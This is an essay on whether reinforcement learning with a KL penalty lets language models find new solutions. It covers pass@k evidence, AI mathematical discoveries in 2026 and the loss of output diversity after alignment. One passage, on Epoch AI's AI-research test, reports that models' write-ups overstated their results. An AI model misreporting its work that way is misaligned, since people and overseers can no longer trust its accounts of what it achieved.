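If an illegal rewrite appears in one of two successes and in both of two failures, its rate in successes minus its rate in failures is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so GRPO makes the rewrite less likely. Rejection fine-tuning trains only on the successes, so it makes the rewrite more likely.

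Pretraining also had to give models experience of chaining contractions, as well as knowledge of each step. Models that had often seen several contractions in a row went on to develop macros. A control model saw about as many contractions overall, but more of them were isolated, and it developed far fewer macros.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can build a procedure that sampling from the original model would practically never produce. However, the procedure is less novel than the zeros suggest. The hard problems follow the same rules as the easy ones and are hard because the token limit rules out the long solution, so the model learned to compress a solution whose steps it already knew.

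A second experiment used Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, to simplify logic circuits. Fine-tuning first taught it to remove one gate at a time, with the gates written as meaningless symbols so that it couldn't rely on existing knowledge. GRPO then rewarded correct final answers within 128 tokens. On four levels that required shortcuts, with 40 circuits each, the GRPO-trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits, given 16 attempts at each circuit. Before GRPO, the fine-tuned model rarely solved any, even with 1,024 attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues checked every step of the successful answers and found them all valid.

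The shortcuts carried over to some new cases. Training required the model to use the fact that "Y XOR Y" is always false and can be dropped from certain expressions. On 7 of 9 circuits, the model correctly applied the same fact in a kind of expression that training had never required. It did not apply a structurally different rule, which reduces "(X AND Y) OR X" to X, in any of the 11 circuits where that rule would have helped.

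### Agents that look things up

An agent that uses tools can also combine simple steps by using information it receives during an attempt. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, it has to look up the director's name before it can search for the nationality, so extra attempts with a single search each would not help.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, extend pass@k to PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows at most T rounds of tool use. When T is zero, this is ordinary pass@k. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions that require a search tool. Training included a KL penalty, whose weight they do not give. They report that the policy drifted about 4 to 15 nats per attempt from the starting model, and 15 nats is enough to make a behaviour certain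 when the starting model had a one-in-three-million chance of producing it.

They tested 100 questions of each kind, with 64 attempts per question and up to five searches per attempt. On questions where the second search depends on the first, the starting model solved 77 and the trained model solved 81, gaining five and losing one. With a single attempt, the trained model scored slightly lower than the starting model, at 33.5% against 36.3%, so the two models' curves crossed in the opposite direction to those in Yue and colleagues' work. On mathematics without tools, the trained model gained three problems and lost three.

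The numbers are too small to support the paper's claim that training expanded what the agent can do. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split of five to one or more uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The confidence intervals also overlap, at 2 to 8 for gains and 1 to 5 for losses. An earlier checkpoint, saved 150 steps before the end, solved only 78 of the questions. Sixty-four attempts may also be too few to reveal a loss that appears only with more attempts, since some crossings in other experiments appear only after about 200.

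The comparison with supervised fine-tuning on expert solutions, which the researchers constructed for the same 200 questions, is probably more informative. The fine-tuned model solved only 73 of the dependent-search questions, losing seven and gaining three. Imitation widened coverage in Yue and colleagues' test of a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, but here it replaced varied searches with a narrow routine.

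In all five problems that the model solved only after reinforcement learning, the starting model had found the right first article but failed to use it properly for the second search. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training made the model more likely to use strategies it already had. This resembles the grammar experiment, in which the parts of the procedure were present but the complete procedure was rare.

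*KARL* (2026), from Databricks, describes a larger search agent that started from the open model GLM 4.5 Air. Its training aims directly at the best policy under a KL penalty. For each sampled answer y, it minimises the squared difference between

β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) and r(y) − V,

where V is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over the sampled answers to that question. After each round, the new model becomes the reference and writes harder practice questions for itself, for up to three rounds.

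The Databricks team trained the agent on two kinds of search, one for an entity that meets many conditions and one for evidence to include in medical reports. It also improved on four kinds of search outside its training data. By combining ten parallel attempts, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in the comparison. *KARL* presents this as generalisation beyond sharpening, meaning that training did more than make the starting model's good answers more frequent. The results on other tasks suggest that the agent learned transferable search habits, but we can't tell from higher scores alone whether the starting model would have found the same answers with more attempts. The method also discards questions on which every attempt fails, so it depends on problems the current model can sometimes solve.

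### When is a crossing real?

Both sides of the debate rely heavily on pass@k curves, which can mislead in several ways. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) first considers the limit on answer length. An attempt counts as wrong if the model reaches this limit before giving its final answer. Models often write longer or less disciplined answers before reinforcement learning than after it, so a short limit can penalise the earlier versions more.

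Yang tested DeepScaleR-1.5B, a model trained with RLVR, against its starting model on the same 1,000 problems with three different limits.

| Token limit | Starting model's answers cut off | DeepScaleR's answers cut off | Does the starting model overtake it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | No |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | Apparently, but without statistical support |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | Yes |

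The short limit hid a crossing here, but it had the opposite effect on programming problems. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, DeepScaleR and ProRL fell behind their starting model at every number of attempts up to 64, because the limit cut off even more of their answers. With 8,000 tokens, neither showed a statistically supported loss.

Chance is another difficulty because the pass@k estimates for 100 and 101 attempts come from almost the same data, so a long stretch of the curve below zero may reflect a single unlucky set of problems. Yang calculates the difference between the two models on each problem and builds an error band that covers the whole curve at once. Yang counts a crossing only if the trained model is clearly ahead at some number of attempts and clearly behind at a larger one.

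By this standard, much of the early evidence is weak. Yang re-tested four of the SimpleRL-Zoo models that Yue and colleagues had used. All four curves appeared to cross, but only one met the criterion. It did so narrowly, and failed after a correction for the number of comparisons. The models may still have lost coverage. In one of Yang's simulations, a test with 1,000 problems and 256 attempts at each had only a 21% chance of detecting a small loss. Adding problems raises that chance much more than adding attempts.

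Yang then assembled 1,060 competition problems, removed any that overlapped with DeepScaleR's training data, and allowed 32,000 tokens per attempt. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters now clearly led their starting models at one attempt but trailed them at 128. ProRL went from 11.4 points ahead to 2.1 behind, and DeepScaleR went from 7.6 ahead to 2.0 behind. The results did not support a similar loss for two 7-billion-parameter models, and one of them, AceReason-Nemotron, stayed ahead of its starting model at every number of attempts tested.

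The losses came from a small group of problems. ProRL failed all 128 attempts at 33 problems that its starting model had solved at least once, and it solved about 11 that the starting model never had. Wu and colleagues found close to the same three-to-one ratio of losses to gains with different problems and far more attempts. ProRL solved most of the other hard problems more often than its starting model did, but the effect was uneven. The starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts, while ProRL solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none.

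On the problems it had lost, the trained model usually finished its answer normally but kept making the same mistake. In one solution, it stated that several regions overlapped, which was the key to the correct answer, and then rejected this. It gave the same wrong fraction in 125 of 128 attempts at that problem. When Yang gave ProRL the first 4,096 tokens of correct solutions to nine such problems, it completed them correctly only 17% of the time.

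To separate the effect of training from other differences between public models, Yang also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for 100 GRPO updates in four configurations, three with a KL weight of 0.001 and one with 0.0001. On 3,000 new problems, all four fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts, and at 4,096 attempts they still solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than it did. Only one of these crossings met Yang's full criterion. A model fine-tuned on written solutions solved 24 more problems than the base model at 4,096 attempts.

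### What pass@k leaves out

An attempt can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. This matters more as the number of attempts grows, especially on the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would be right at least once in 8,192 attempts on almost every problem. The starting model in the study by Wu and colleagues was evidently not guessing that evenly, since it still missed two of the 30 problems. But a model whose wrong answers vary is more likely to reach the right answer by chance than one that repeats the same mistake. In Yang's experiment, GRPO cut the average number of different answers to a problem from 18 to about 4, which would make the trained models less likely to be right by chance even if their reasoning were just as good.

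Yue and colleagues checked for guessing by reading the reasoning behind every correct answer to the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model to 23 of 25. On the AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. They also removed AIME problems that the base model could sometimes answer without showing any reasoning, and the curves still crossed on the remaining 18. Guessing probably doesn't explain most of their result, but these checks are too small to settle what happens after thousands of attempts.

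A stricter measure, CoT-Pass@k, counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. Wu and colleagues report that its proposers found RLVR encourages correct reasoning more strongly than ordinary pass@k suggests. Guessing is less of a problem in programming, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

Pass@k also counts only solved problems, so a model's score stays the same if it finds an original proof of something that the base model could already prove. In the grammar experiment, a macro contraction used on a Difficulty 1 problem would have been visible only in the record of each step.

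Finally, the attempts in pass@k are independent, while a real system can compare its attempts and continue working. In a test on internal company documents, the Databricks team had their agent make five attempts, then read them and write a final answer. The final answer was better than all five attempts 23.7% of the time. The best of a model's separate samples can therefore understate what the model can do.

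### When does training add something new?

The size of the KL penalty does not separate the gains from the losses.

| Experiment | KL penalty | Overall change in what the model could solve |
|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | None | Loss |
| Yang, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.001 or 0.0001 | Small loss |
| Wu and colleagues, ProRL | Yes, with reference resets | Loss, with some gains |
| Abdulsalam and colleagues, grammar | 0.001 | Gain on hard problems |
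| Zhai and colleagues, dependent searches | Yes, 4–15 nats of drift | Small, uncertain gain |

At a weight of 0.001, the penalty for a rare solution was negligible. Yang's tenfold reduction in the penalty did not help. At 4,096 attempts, the model with the weaker penalty solved 14 fewer problems than the base model, and the comparable model with the stronger penalty solved 10 fewer than the base model.

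One result does count against the penalty. When Yue and colleagues added a KL term with a weight of 0.001 to their training, accuracy at one attempt hardly changed but pass@128 was much lower. At that weight, the penalty for departing from the reference is too small to explain the drop. The drop may be related to how GRPO implementations calculate the penalty, since Shah and colleagues found that the usual version has a biased gradient, but a single comparison isn't enough to confirm this. None of the experiments with a known weight tests values around 0.1, where the penalty for a rare solution can exceed the reward.

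The model's starting abilities seem to matter more. Reinforcement learning adds most when the model can do the individual steps but rarely combines them, as in the grammar, the circuits and the two-part searches. If it already solves most problems of a certain kind, there is little left to gain, and training can make it permanently fail problems it used to solve occasionally. Even on an unfamiliar task, the model needs some successes to learn from, which Abdulsalam and colleagues provided by mixing easier problems with harder ones.

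Longer training can help or hurt. The macros in the grammar experiment became common only after thousands of iterations, so a run of 100 or 450 steps may end too early for anything similar to appear. Yet Yue and colleagues found that coverage fell as training continued, and ProRL's much longer training still lost more solutions than it gained. This may depend on what the later training rewards. The grammar task kept presenting problems that only a shortcut could solve, whereas more practice on problems that a routine can already solve mostly rewards the routine.

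Preference training has the same sampling problem, and it may be worse at building new procedures. In the grammar experiment, GRPO kept illegal shortcuts rare by comparing successes with failures, which the reward reliably distinguished. If a reward model scored a familiar-looking failure above an unfamiliar success, the same update would reinforce the failure.

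## Have models trained this way made discoveries?

Benchmark problems have known answers, so they can only show whether training took a model beyond its base model. Open problems are a stronger test of novelty because nobody has solved them before. Language models solved many open problems in 2026, but it is harder to tell what this implies about the KL penalty, because developers describe the proofs in far more detail than the training.

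### Results from 2026

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 open problems in mathematics. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

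*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviews the release. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by trying many candidates, whereas a general proof has to cover infinitely many cases. By 10 October, 42% of the results had a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

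One of the manuscripts concerns Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to find an algorithm that decides whether any given equation, such as y² = x³ − 2, has a solution in whole numbers. (Here x = 3, y = 5 is a solution.) Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such algorithm exists, but they did not know whether one exists for solutions in fractions. The natural plan for ruling one out was to find a set of equations that has a solution for a given fraction exactly when that fraction is a whole number. Adding those equations for each unknown would turn any whole-number problem into an equivalent problem about fractions, so an algorithm for fractions would also solve the whole-number problem, which is impossible.

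Nobody could find such equations. The model's 62-page proof reaches the same conclusion without them, using two other new number theory results from the same release. The new idea was to avoid the step that the natural plan depended on.

In another case, the result was more original than the method. The zeros of the Riemann zeta function determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, and the Riemann hypothesis is that all the important ones lie on the centre line of a vertical strip. Mathematicians had been able to exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver of the strip. The model excluded them from a quarter of it, an eighth on each side. (A proof of the full hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.) The mathematician Frank Calegari thought nobody had imagined proving this much without also proving the hypothesis. Yet the manuscript describes its contribution as making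 two existing methods compatible, and Leech and colleagues quote a verdict of "nothing much" on its originality. So a model can apparently reach a result that experts thought out of reach mostly by combining methods they already knew.

Later in October, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the exponential time hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether you can make a logical formula true by choosing "true" or "false" for each of its n variables. Trying every combination takes about 2^n steps. The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, was that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Apart from a constant in the exponent and a much smaller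 factor, it is

2^( n · log log n / √(log n) ).

The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually drops below cn for any c > 0.

According to the provenance statement for Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

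Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that a computer could store. Running the algorithm would therefore never have revealed its advantage over exhaustive search, and a reward based on speed in practice would have missed the discovery. The model had to find an argument about inputs that nobody can test.

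In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) gave a fuller account of the method behind an earlier result, a better lower bound on the fraction of zeta zeros that satisfy the Riemann hypothesis. Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, had asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the hypothesis itself. It tried 650 ideas, and none worked. After Sumner asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran 2,400 shell commands and made thousands of numerical checks against known zeros. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens, and the model chose the mathematical direction throughout.

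### What supplied the novelty?

A discovery could have come from the trained policy, long reasoning, a large number of attempts, a search program around the model, or a checker that threw out bad ideas.

Large numbers of independent attempts can't explain most of the October release. If the model had a one-in-a-million chance of solving each of the 4,000 problems, it would have had only a 0.4% chance of solving any of them with one attempt at each. Its chance must have been far higher for many of the problems it solved. But three hours of Pro thinking could include several parallel attempts, and OpenAI published prompts and reasoning summaries for only ten results. Choosing the problems was also a kind of search, so someone who needed one particular theorem would have had a much worse chance than they might guess from the number of manuscripts.

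This evidence doesn't show what the base model could have done. A problem can stay open because few people have worked on it, and a base model might be able to prove it once in a thousand attempts. The proof would then be new to mathematics, even though the base model could already produce it. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include a pass@k comparison that would show whether this was the case.

In long reasoning, unlike repeated sampling, later attempts can build on earlier ones. A model that has ruled out 650 ideas can use what it learned from them, or at least avoid repeating them. The policy still determines which ideas the model drops and which partial results it keeps, and reinforcement learning could plausibly have trained it to make those choices well. It is therefore difficult in practice to separate the effect of long reasoning from that of the policy.

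The proof checker seems to have had a limited role during the search. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the standard equations for fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time. According to the company's timeline, quoted by Willison (2026) under the same title, the agents reached their solution after about 88 hours, and the Lean version took another 17. The model behind OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* also formalised its arguments after finding them, so in both cases Lean confirmed a finished argument. In Anthropic's zeta work, by contrast, the model used numerical checks while it was still searching. A checker may also have supplied rewards earlier, during training.

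The scale of the search varied widely. OpenAI used 10,000 agents for the Navier–Stokes effort, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). The tokens needed to find all the solutions in *Ten advances* would have cost roughly $2,000, or about $200 per problem. Some discoveries evidently don't need a large outer search, but we can't tell whether one agent would have found the Navier–Stokes proof.

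That proof also shows how outside information can make it hard to tell whether a model made a discovery on its own. OpenAI began its attempt after hearing rumours that two of the Millennium Prize problems had been solved. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on the problem for almost a year, with a lot of help from Claude and from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In a statement that Willison quotes, Buckmaster says he asked whether OpenAI's model had been trained on the drafts they put into Codex. OpenAI replied that the model did not look up user data, but by Buckmaster's account it did not answer the question about training. Even a rumour is useful information, because it suggests that a problem is solvable and worth a large search.

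### Search around a fixed model

Older search systems make it easier to see how much a model can discover without further training. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes et al., Google DeepMind, 2023) presents FunSearch, in which the language model's weights never change. The model writes short programs, an evaluator runs and scores them, and the best ones go into later prompts as examples to improve on. A typical search sampled around a million programs. One problem was to choose as many points as possible from an eight-dimensional grid, with three positions in each dimension, so that no three lie on a line. FunSearch found a set of 512 points, up from the previous record of 496.

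AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the same basic loop with stronger models and can edit much longer programs. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method known since 1969. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

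These discoveries did not require the model to depart from its reference. A KL penalty compares the policy and the reference on the same prompt, while the search keeps changing the prompt. Saving each improvement takes far fewer attempts than writing the finished program in one go, as in the earlier example of a proof checked one step at a time. A model with a KL divergence of zero can therefore reach a solution that it would never write from the original prompt, provided that the evaluator can score partial progress. This does not work for a proof that is marked only right or wrong, unless something can judge its steps.

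*Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026), by Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson, gives some idea of how much the model contributes. They evolved the update rules that reinforcement learning algorithms use to turn experience into changes in a policy. They prohibited several standard mechanisms to force the search away from familiar answers. When the search combined two rules, it chose the second partly for its performance and partly for how much its code differed from the first. Each candidate then went through 25 full training runs, five on each of five simulated control tasks.

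The best rules proposed by GPT-5.2 scored 0.65 to 0.69 after ten generations, on a normalised scale from 0 to 1. Under the same procedure, the best rules from Claude 4.5 Opus scored only 0.37 to 0.47. There were just two runs per model, but the gap suggests that the choice of model still matters when search is used. After further tuning, the discovered algorithms were competitive with established ones, which is respectable given that they could not use the usual mechanisms. However, their novelty came partly from a ban on the obvious solutions.

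### Training during the search

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) presents TTT-Discover, which trains the open model gpt-oss-120b with reinforcement learning while the model searches for solutions to a single problem. Like the evolutionary systems, TTT-Discover returns to promising earlier solutions, but it also updates the weights so the model can learn from its attempts.

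Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises average reward, which is the wrong goal when only the best solution counts. TTT-Discover instead maximises

log( average of exp( k · reward ) ),

where a larger k puts more emphasis on exceptional results. Compare a policy that always scores 0.5 with one that scores 1 in a tenth of its attempts and 0 in the rest. The first has the higher average, 0.5 against 0.1. With k at 10, the new objective gives the first policy 5.0 and the second about 7.7, so training favours the one that occasionally does something excellent.

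This method uses a KL penalty to discourage the policy from drifting from its initial model. It also chooses k for each starting point by limiting the KL divergence between the current policy and its reward-weighted version, which stops a single lucky result from dominating an update.

With both restrictions in place, TTT-Discover set new records in several fields. One was on a problem posed by Paul Erdős, which asks how to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups so that no difference between their members occurs too often. AlphaEvolve had lowered the best upper bound on the relevant constant to 0.380924, and TTT-Discover lowered it to 0.380876. In a competition to write fast code for graphics processors, TTT-Discover's program ran up to twice as fast as the previous best. Each problem cost a few hundred dollars.

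This result is better evidence about the KL penalty than any of the October proofs, because the researchers describe the training, which included one. It shows that a KL penalty does not always prevent discovery. It provides little evidence about long training runs on many tasks, because TTT-Discover starts with a fresh copy of the model for each problem. The method also needs a score that improves gradually. Finding a better numerical bound is also a less demanding kind of discovery than a proof built on a new idea.

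### Elicitation or creation?

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) defines a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can practically produce within a finite budget for sampling, search and training. The paper uses "elicitation" for training that raises the probability of a behaviour already in that set, and "creation" for training that changes the set itself.

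They distinguish four situations:

- **Already reliable.** The model can do the task under ordinary sampling, and training makes it more consistent.
- **In the tail.** The behaviour is rare but appears with enough samples. Training can make it common, and test scores may jump, but this is still elicitation.
- **Behind a barrier.** Success depends on a chain of unlikely intermediate steps, which ordinary sampling seldom keeps alive long enough to finish.
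- **Unsupported.** The behaviour has no probability under the base model, so there is nothing to reinforce.

On this account, new capabilities come mostly from methods that help a model reach solutions it would rarely find on its own. Search can preserve unfinished ideas, a verifier can reward useful steps, and tools can supply information the model lacked. Supervised fine-tuning can also create capabilities if its examples come from a search or a stronger model. Training with a strong KL penalty mainly reweights what the base model could already do.

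On the opposing view, reinforcement learning itself deserves the credit. Checking an answer is often easier than demonstrating how to find it, so a model trained against a checker may discover strategies that no person has shown it. Li and Liu accept that this happens but attribute it to the whole system, since they think the reward works because search or interaction produced something worth rewarding.

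That reply does not easily explain the invented-grammar experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues, which used no search program or tools. Its policy still learned shortcuts that the pretrained model practically never found. If the easier problems in its training count as "new information", then much ordinary reinforcement learning would count as creation. Each update also changes what the policy samples next, so many small reweightings can lead to outputs that the first policy could not practically reach.

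The boundary also changes with the budget, as the threshold for empirical support does. Li and Liu acknowledge this and offer the concept as a diagnostic aid, with no unique way to measure it. I think the concept is most useful as a standard of evidence. A claim of creation should include the budget at which the earlier model failed and the mechanism that changed the outcome.

The model was presumably no longer training when it wrote the October manuscripts, so it could already produce the proofs with a few hours of reasoning. We don't have evidence of whether an earlier stage of training gave it that ability.

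### Where the models still fall short

Success in mathematics does not automatically carry over to other kinds of invention. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their write-ups also overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence about invention.

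In mathematics, GPT-5.6 Sol had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for more than half a century. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* describes a prompt that included an instruction not to give up. Whatever KL penalty OpenAI used to train the model was the same for both tasks, so the penalty alone can't explain the difference in results.

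Feedback is a more likely explanation, though Epoch AI's test doesn't establish it. A model can check a proof line by line as it writes. To judge a training method, it has to run an experiment, which costs money, and interpret a noisy result. The overstated write-ups fit this explanation, because a model that misjudges its own results will build on the wrong ones.

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* treats the results available by July 2026 as an existence proof that AI can contribute significantly to research mathematics. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow has given up predicting what AI will prove next, but he still expects the P versus NP problem to need new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own.

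### What developers disclose about the penalty

Neither OpenAI's announcement of the October results nor Anthropic's provenance statement for its 3-SAT paper mentions a KL penalty. The companies have described their training only in very general terms. When an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei credited advances in "general-purpose reinforcement learning" and greater use of computing at test time, in a post that Willison quotes. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, OpenAI attributed a later result, on an 80-year-old geometry problem, to a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics.

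The 14 million tokens of work are compatible with a penalty, with a reference that moved during training, or with no penalty at all. A penalty added up over that many tokens could outweigh the reward. If a policy drifted from its reference by only 0.001 nats per token, the total would be 14,000 nats, and with β at 0.001 the penalty would be 14 times the reward for a correct proof. But Anthropic's model may not have trained on attempts nearly that long, and some training methods average the penalty over tokens instead of adding it up.

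We also don't know how much preference training the unreleased models had received. GPT-5.6 Sol is a better test because OpenAI released it as an assistant for the public, and developers normally use preference training to make assistants. Its proof is good evidence that a model can still make a discovery after preference training. We can't tell from the proof whether the training helped, or whether the same model would have found more without it. To find out, a developer would have to train copies of one base model with different values of β, including zero, and give them all the same open problems.

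## How much diversity do aligned language models lose?

Companies say little about how they train their models, but anyone can ask a model the same question many times and measure how much the answers differ. Researchers who compare models before and after alignment this way usually find a large drop. In the most detailed study, the finished Olmo 3 models kept a little over a third of the base model's variety of meaning. It is harder to judge how much this loss matters, because some of the lost variety was in wrong answers and the usual measures don't capture some differences that people notice.

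### Measuring diversity

The simplest measures count wording. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and a set of outputs is diverse in this sense if few of its n-grams repeat. Longer texts repeat more n-grams by chance, so researchers often use a corrected version called EAD, for expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams. It divides the number of different n-grams, U, by the number that random draws would produce:

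U / ( V · (1 − (1 − 1/V)^T) ),

where V is the size of the vocabulary and T is the total number of n-grams.

Other measures are meant to capture differences in meaning. A separate neural network turns each output into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content have similar embeddings. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if the texts are unrelated. Diversity is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs of outputs.

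Wording and meaning can give opposite results. Suppose you ask two models, three times each, what to buy your father for his birthday.

| First model | Second model |
|---|---|
| Get him a good book. | Get him a book. |
| Buy your dad something to read. | Get him a bike. |
| A novel would make a nice gift. | Get him a dog. |

The first model's output has more varied wording than the second's (16 different words out of 18, compared with 6 out of 12), but it contains only one idea, while the second's contains three.

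An average distance is hard to picture, so some researchers convert it into an effective number of different outputs, the Vendi score. They put the similarities between all K outputs into a K-by-K matrix, divide it by K and find its eigenvalues λ, which add up to 1. The score is

exp( −Σ λ · log λ ),

the exponential of an entropy. Sixteen identical outputs score 1, and sixteen unrelated ones score 16. If the sixteen fall into four equal groups, identical within each group and unrelated between groups, the score is 4. Two outputs with a similarity of 0.9 have eigenvalues of 0.95 and 0.05 and score only 1.22. The Vendi score usually relies on the same embeddings as the average distance, so agreement between the two is not independent evidence.

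Human judgement provides a check on all of these. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had eight people rate the similarity of 90 pairs of responses, with three ratings per pair. Ratings of similarity in meaning correlated at 0.42 with the embedding similarity of whole responses, and at 0.61 with a method that matches the responses sentence by sentence. Ratings of similarity in form, such as length and the use of lists, barely correlated with embedding similarity (0.14). One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but the raters gave it 2 out of 5 overall. High embedding similarity is therefore good evidence that two answers share a topic, but weaker evidence that they make the same points.

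### An early controlled comparison

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) ran one of the first careful comparisons of output diversity before and after RLHF. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, then trained it further using RLHF, with the fine-tuned model as the reference for a KL penalty (β = 0.05). Each model wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts.

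The RLHF model's summaries of a given post were much less diverse than the SFT model's, in both wording and embeddings. The two models did not differ meaningfully on a third measure, which counts how often the outputs imply or contradict one another. GPT-4 also rated the RLHF summaries higher, even on news articles unlike anything in the fine-tuning data.

Kirk and colleagues then compared summaries of different posts, using one summary per post. The RLHF model's summaries were again less diverse, though the gap was much smaller, so its writing was slightly more uniform whatever the subject. Best-of-16 sampling with the same reward model did not make wording or embeddings more uniform, so the reward model alone can't explain the RLHF model's greater uniformity.

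They also tried raising β, which ought to keep the policy closer to the more varied SFT model. Quality fell, as expected, but so did the diversity of summaries of the same post. That is difficult to explain if training reaches the best policy in the formula, so we can't assume that raising β will increase diversity.

Most of the evidence comes from summarisation. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in diversity on general instructions, perhaps because their measures suit short outputs and RLHF models tend to write longer ones. Their comparison also starts from the SFT model, so it leaves out any diversity lost before RLHF.

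### Where Olmo 3 lost its diversity

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, filled that gap by comparing 13 published checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. One is the base model, three are stages of Think, the version that reasons before answering, and three are stages of Instruct, which answers directly. The other six, called RL-Zero, come from reinforcement learning applied straight to the base model. Each checkpoint wrote 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, maths, code, stories and questions about contested values. Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning before measuring diversity, so the results describe only the final answers.

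| | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (average) | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The changes are in percentage points of the base model's average embedding distance, which was 0.32. The distance was 0.12 for Think and 0.11 for Instruct. The average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 for the base model to 1.8 for the finished models, so sixteen answers from a finished model had about as much variety as two unrelated answers.

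The Instruct row is a little misleading because the Instruct model's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model, not the base model. By then, diversity had already fallen to 38% of the base model's level. Further fine-tuning raised it to 62%, and DPO then removed more than a third of that. The recovery suggests that the training examples matter a great deal. Think learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples generated by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources. The two datasets also differ in other ways, such as the inclusion of reasoning, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of using more sources.

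The timing of the losses does not fit well with the argument about the KL penalty. Think lost most of its diversity in supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward or KL penalty. The reinforcement learning stage had no KL penalty either, and only DPO has one built into its objective. With the fine-tuned Think model as the reference, a strong penalty would have kept the policy close to a model that had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity.

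The 93% for RL-Zero is weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves diversity, because most of these models still behaved much like the base model and so would naturally keep most of its diversity. They answered 50–61% of the GSM8K maths problems correctly on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A judge model also rated their stories about as good as the base model's.

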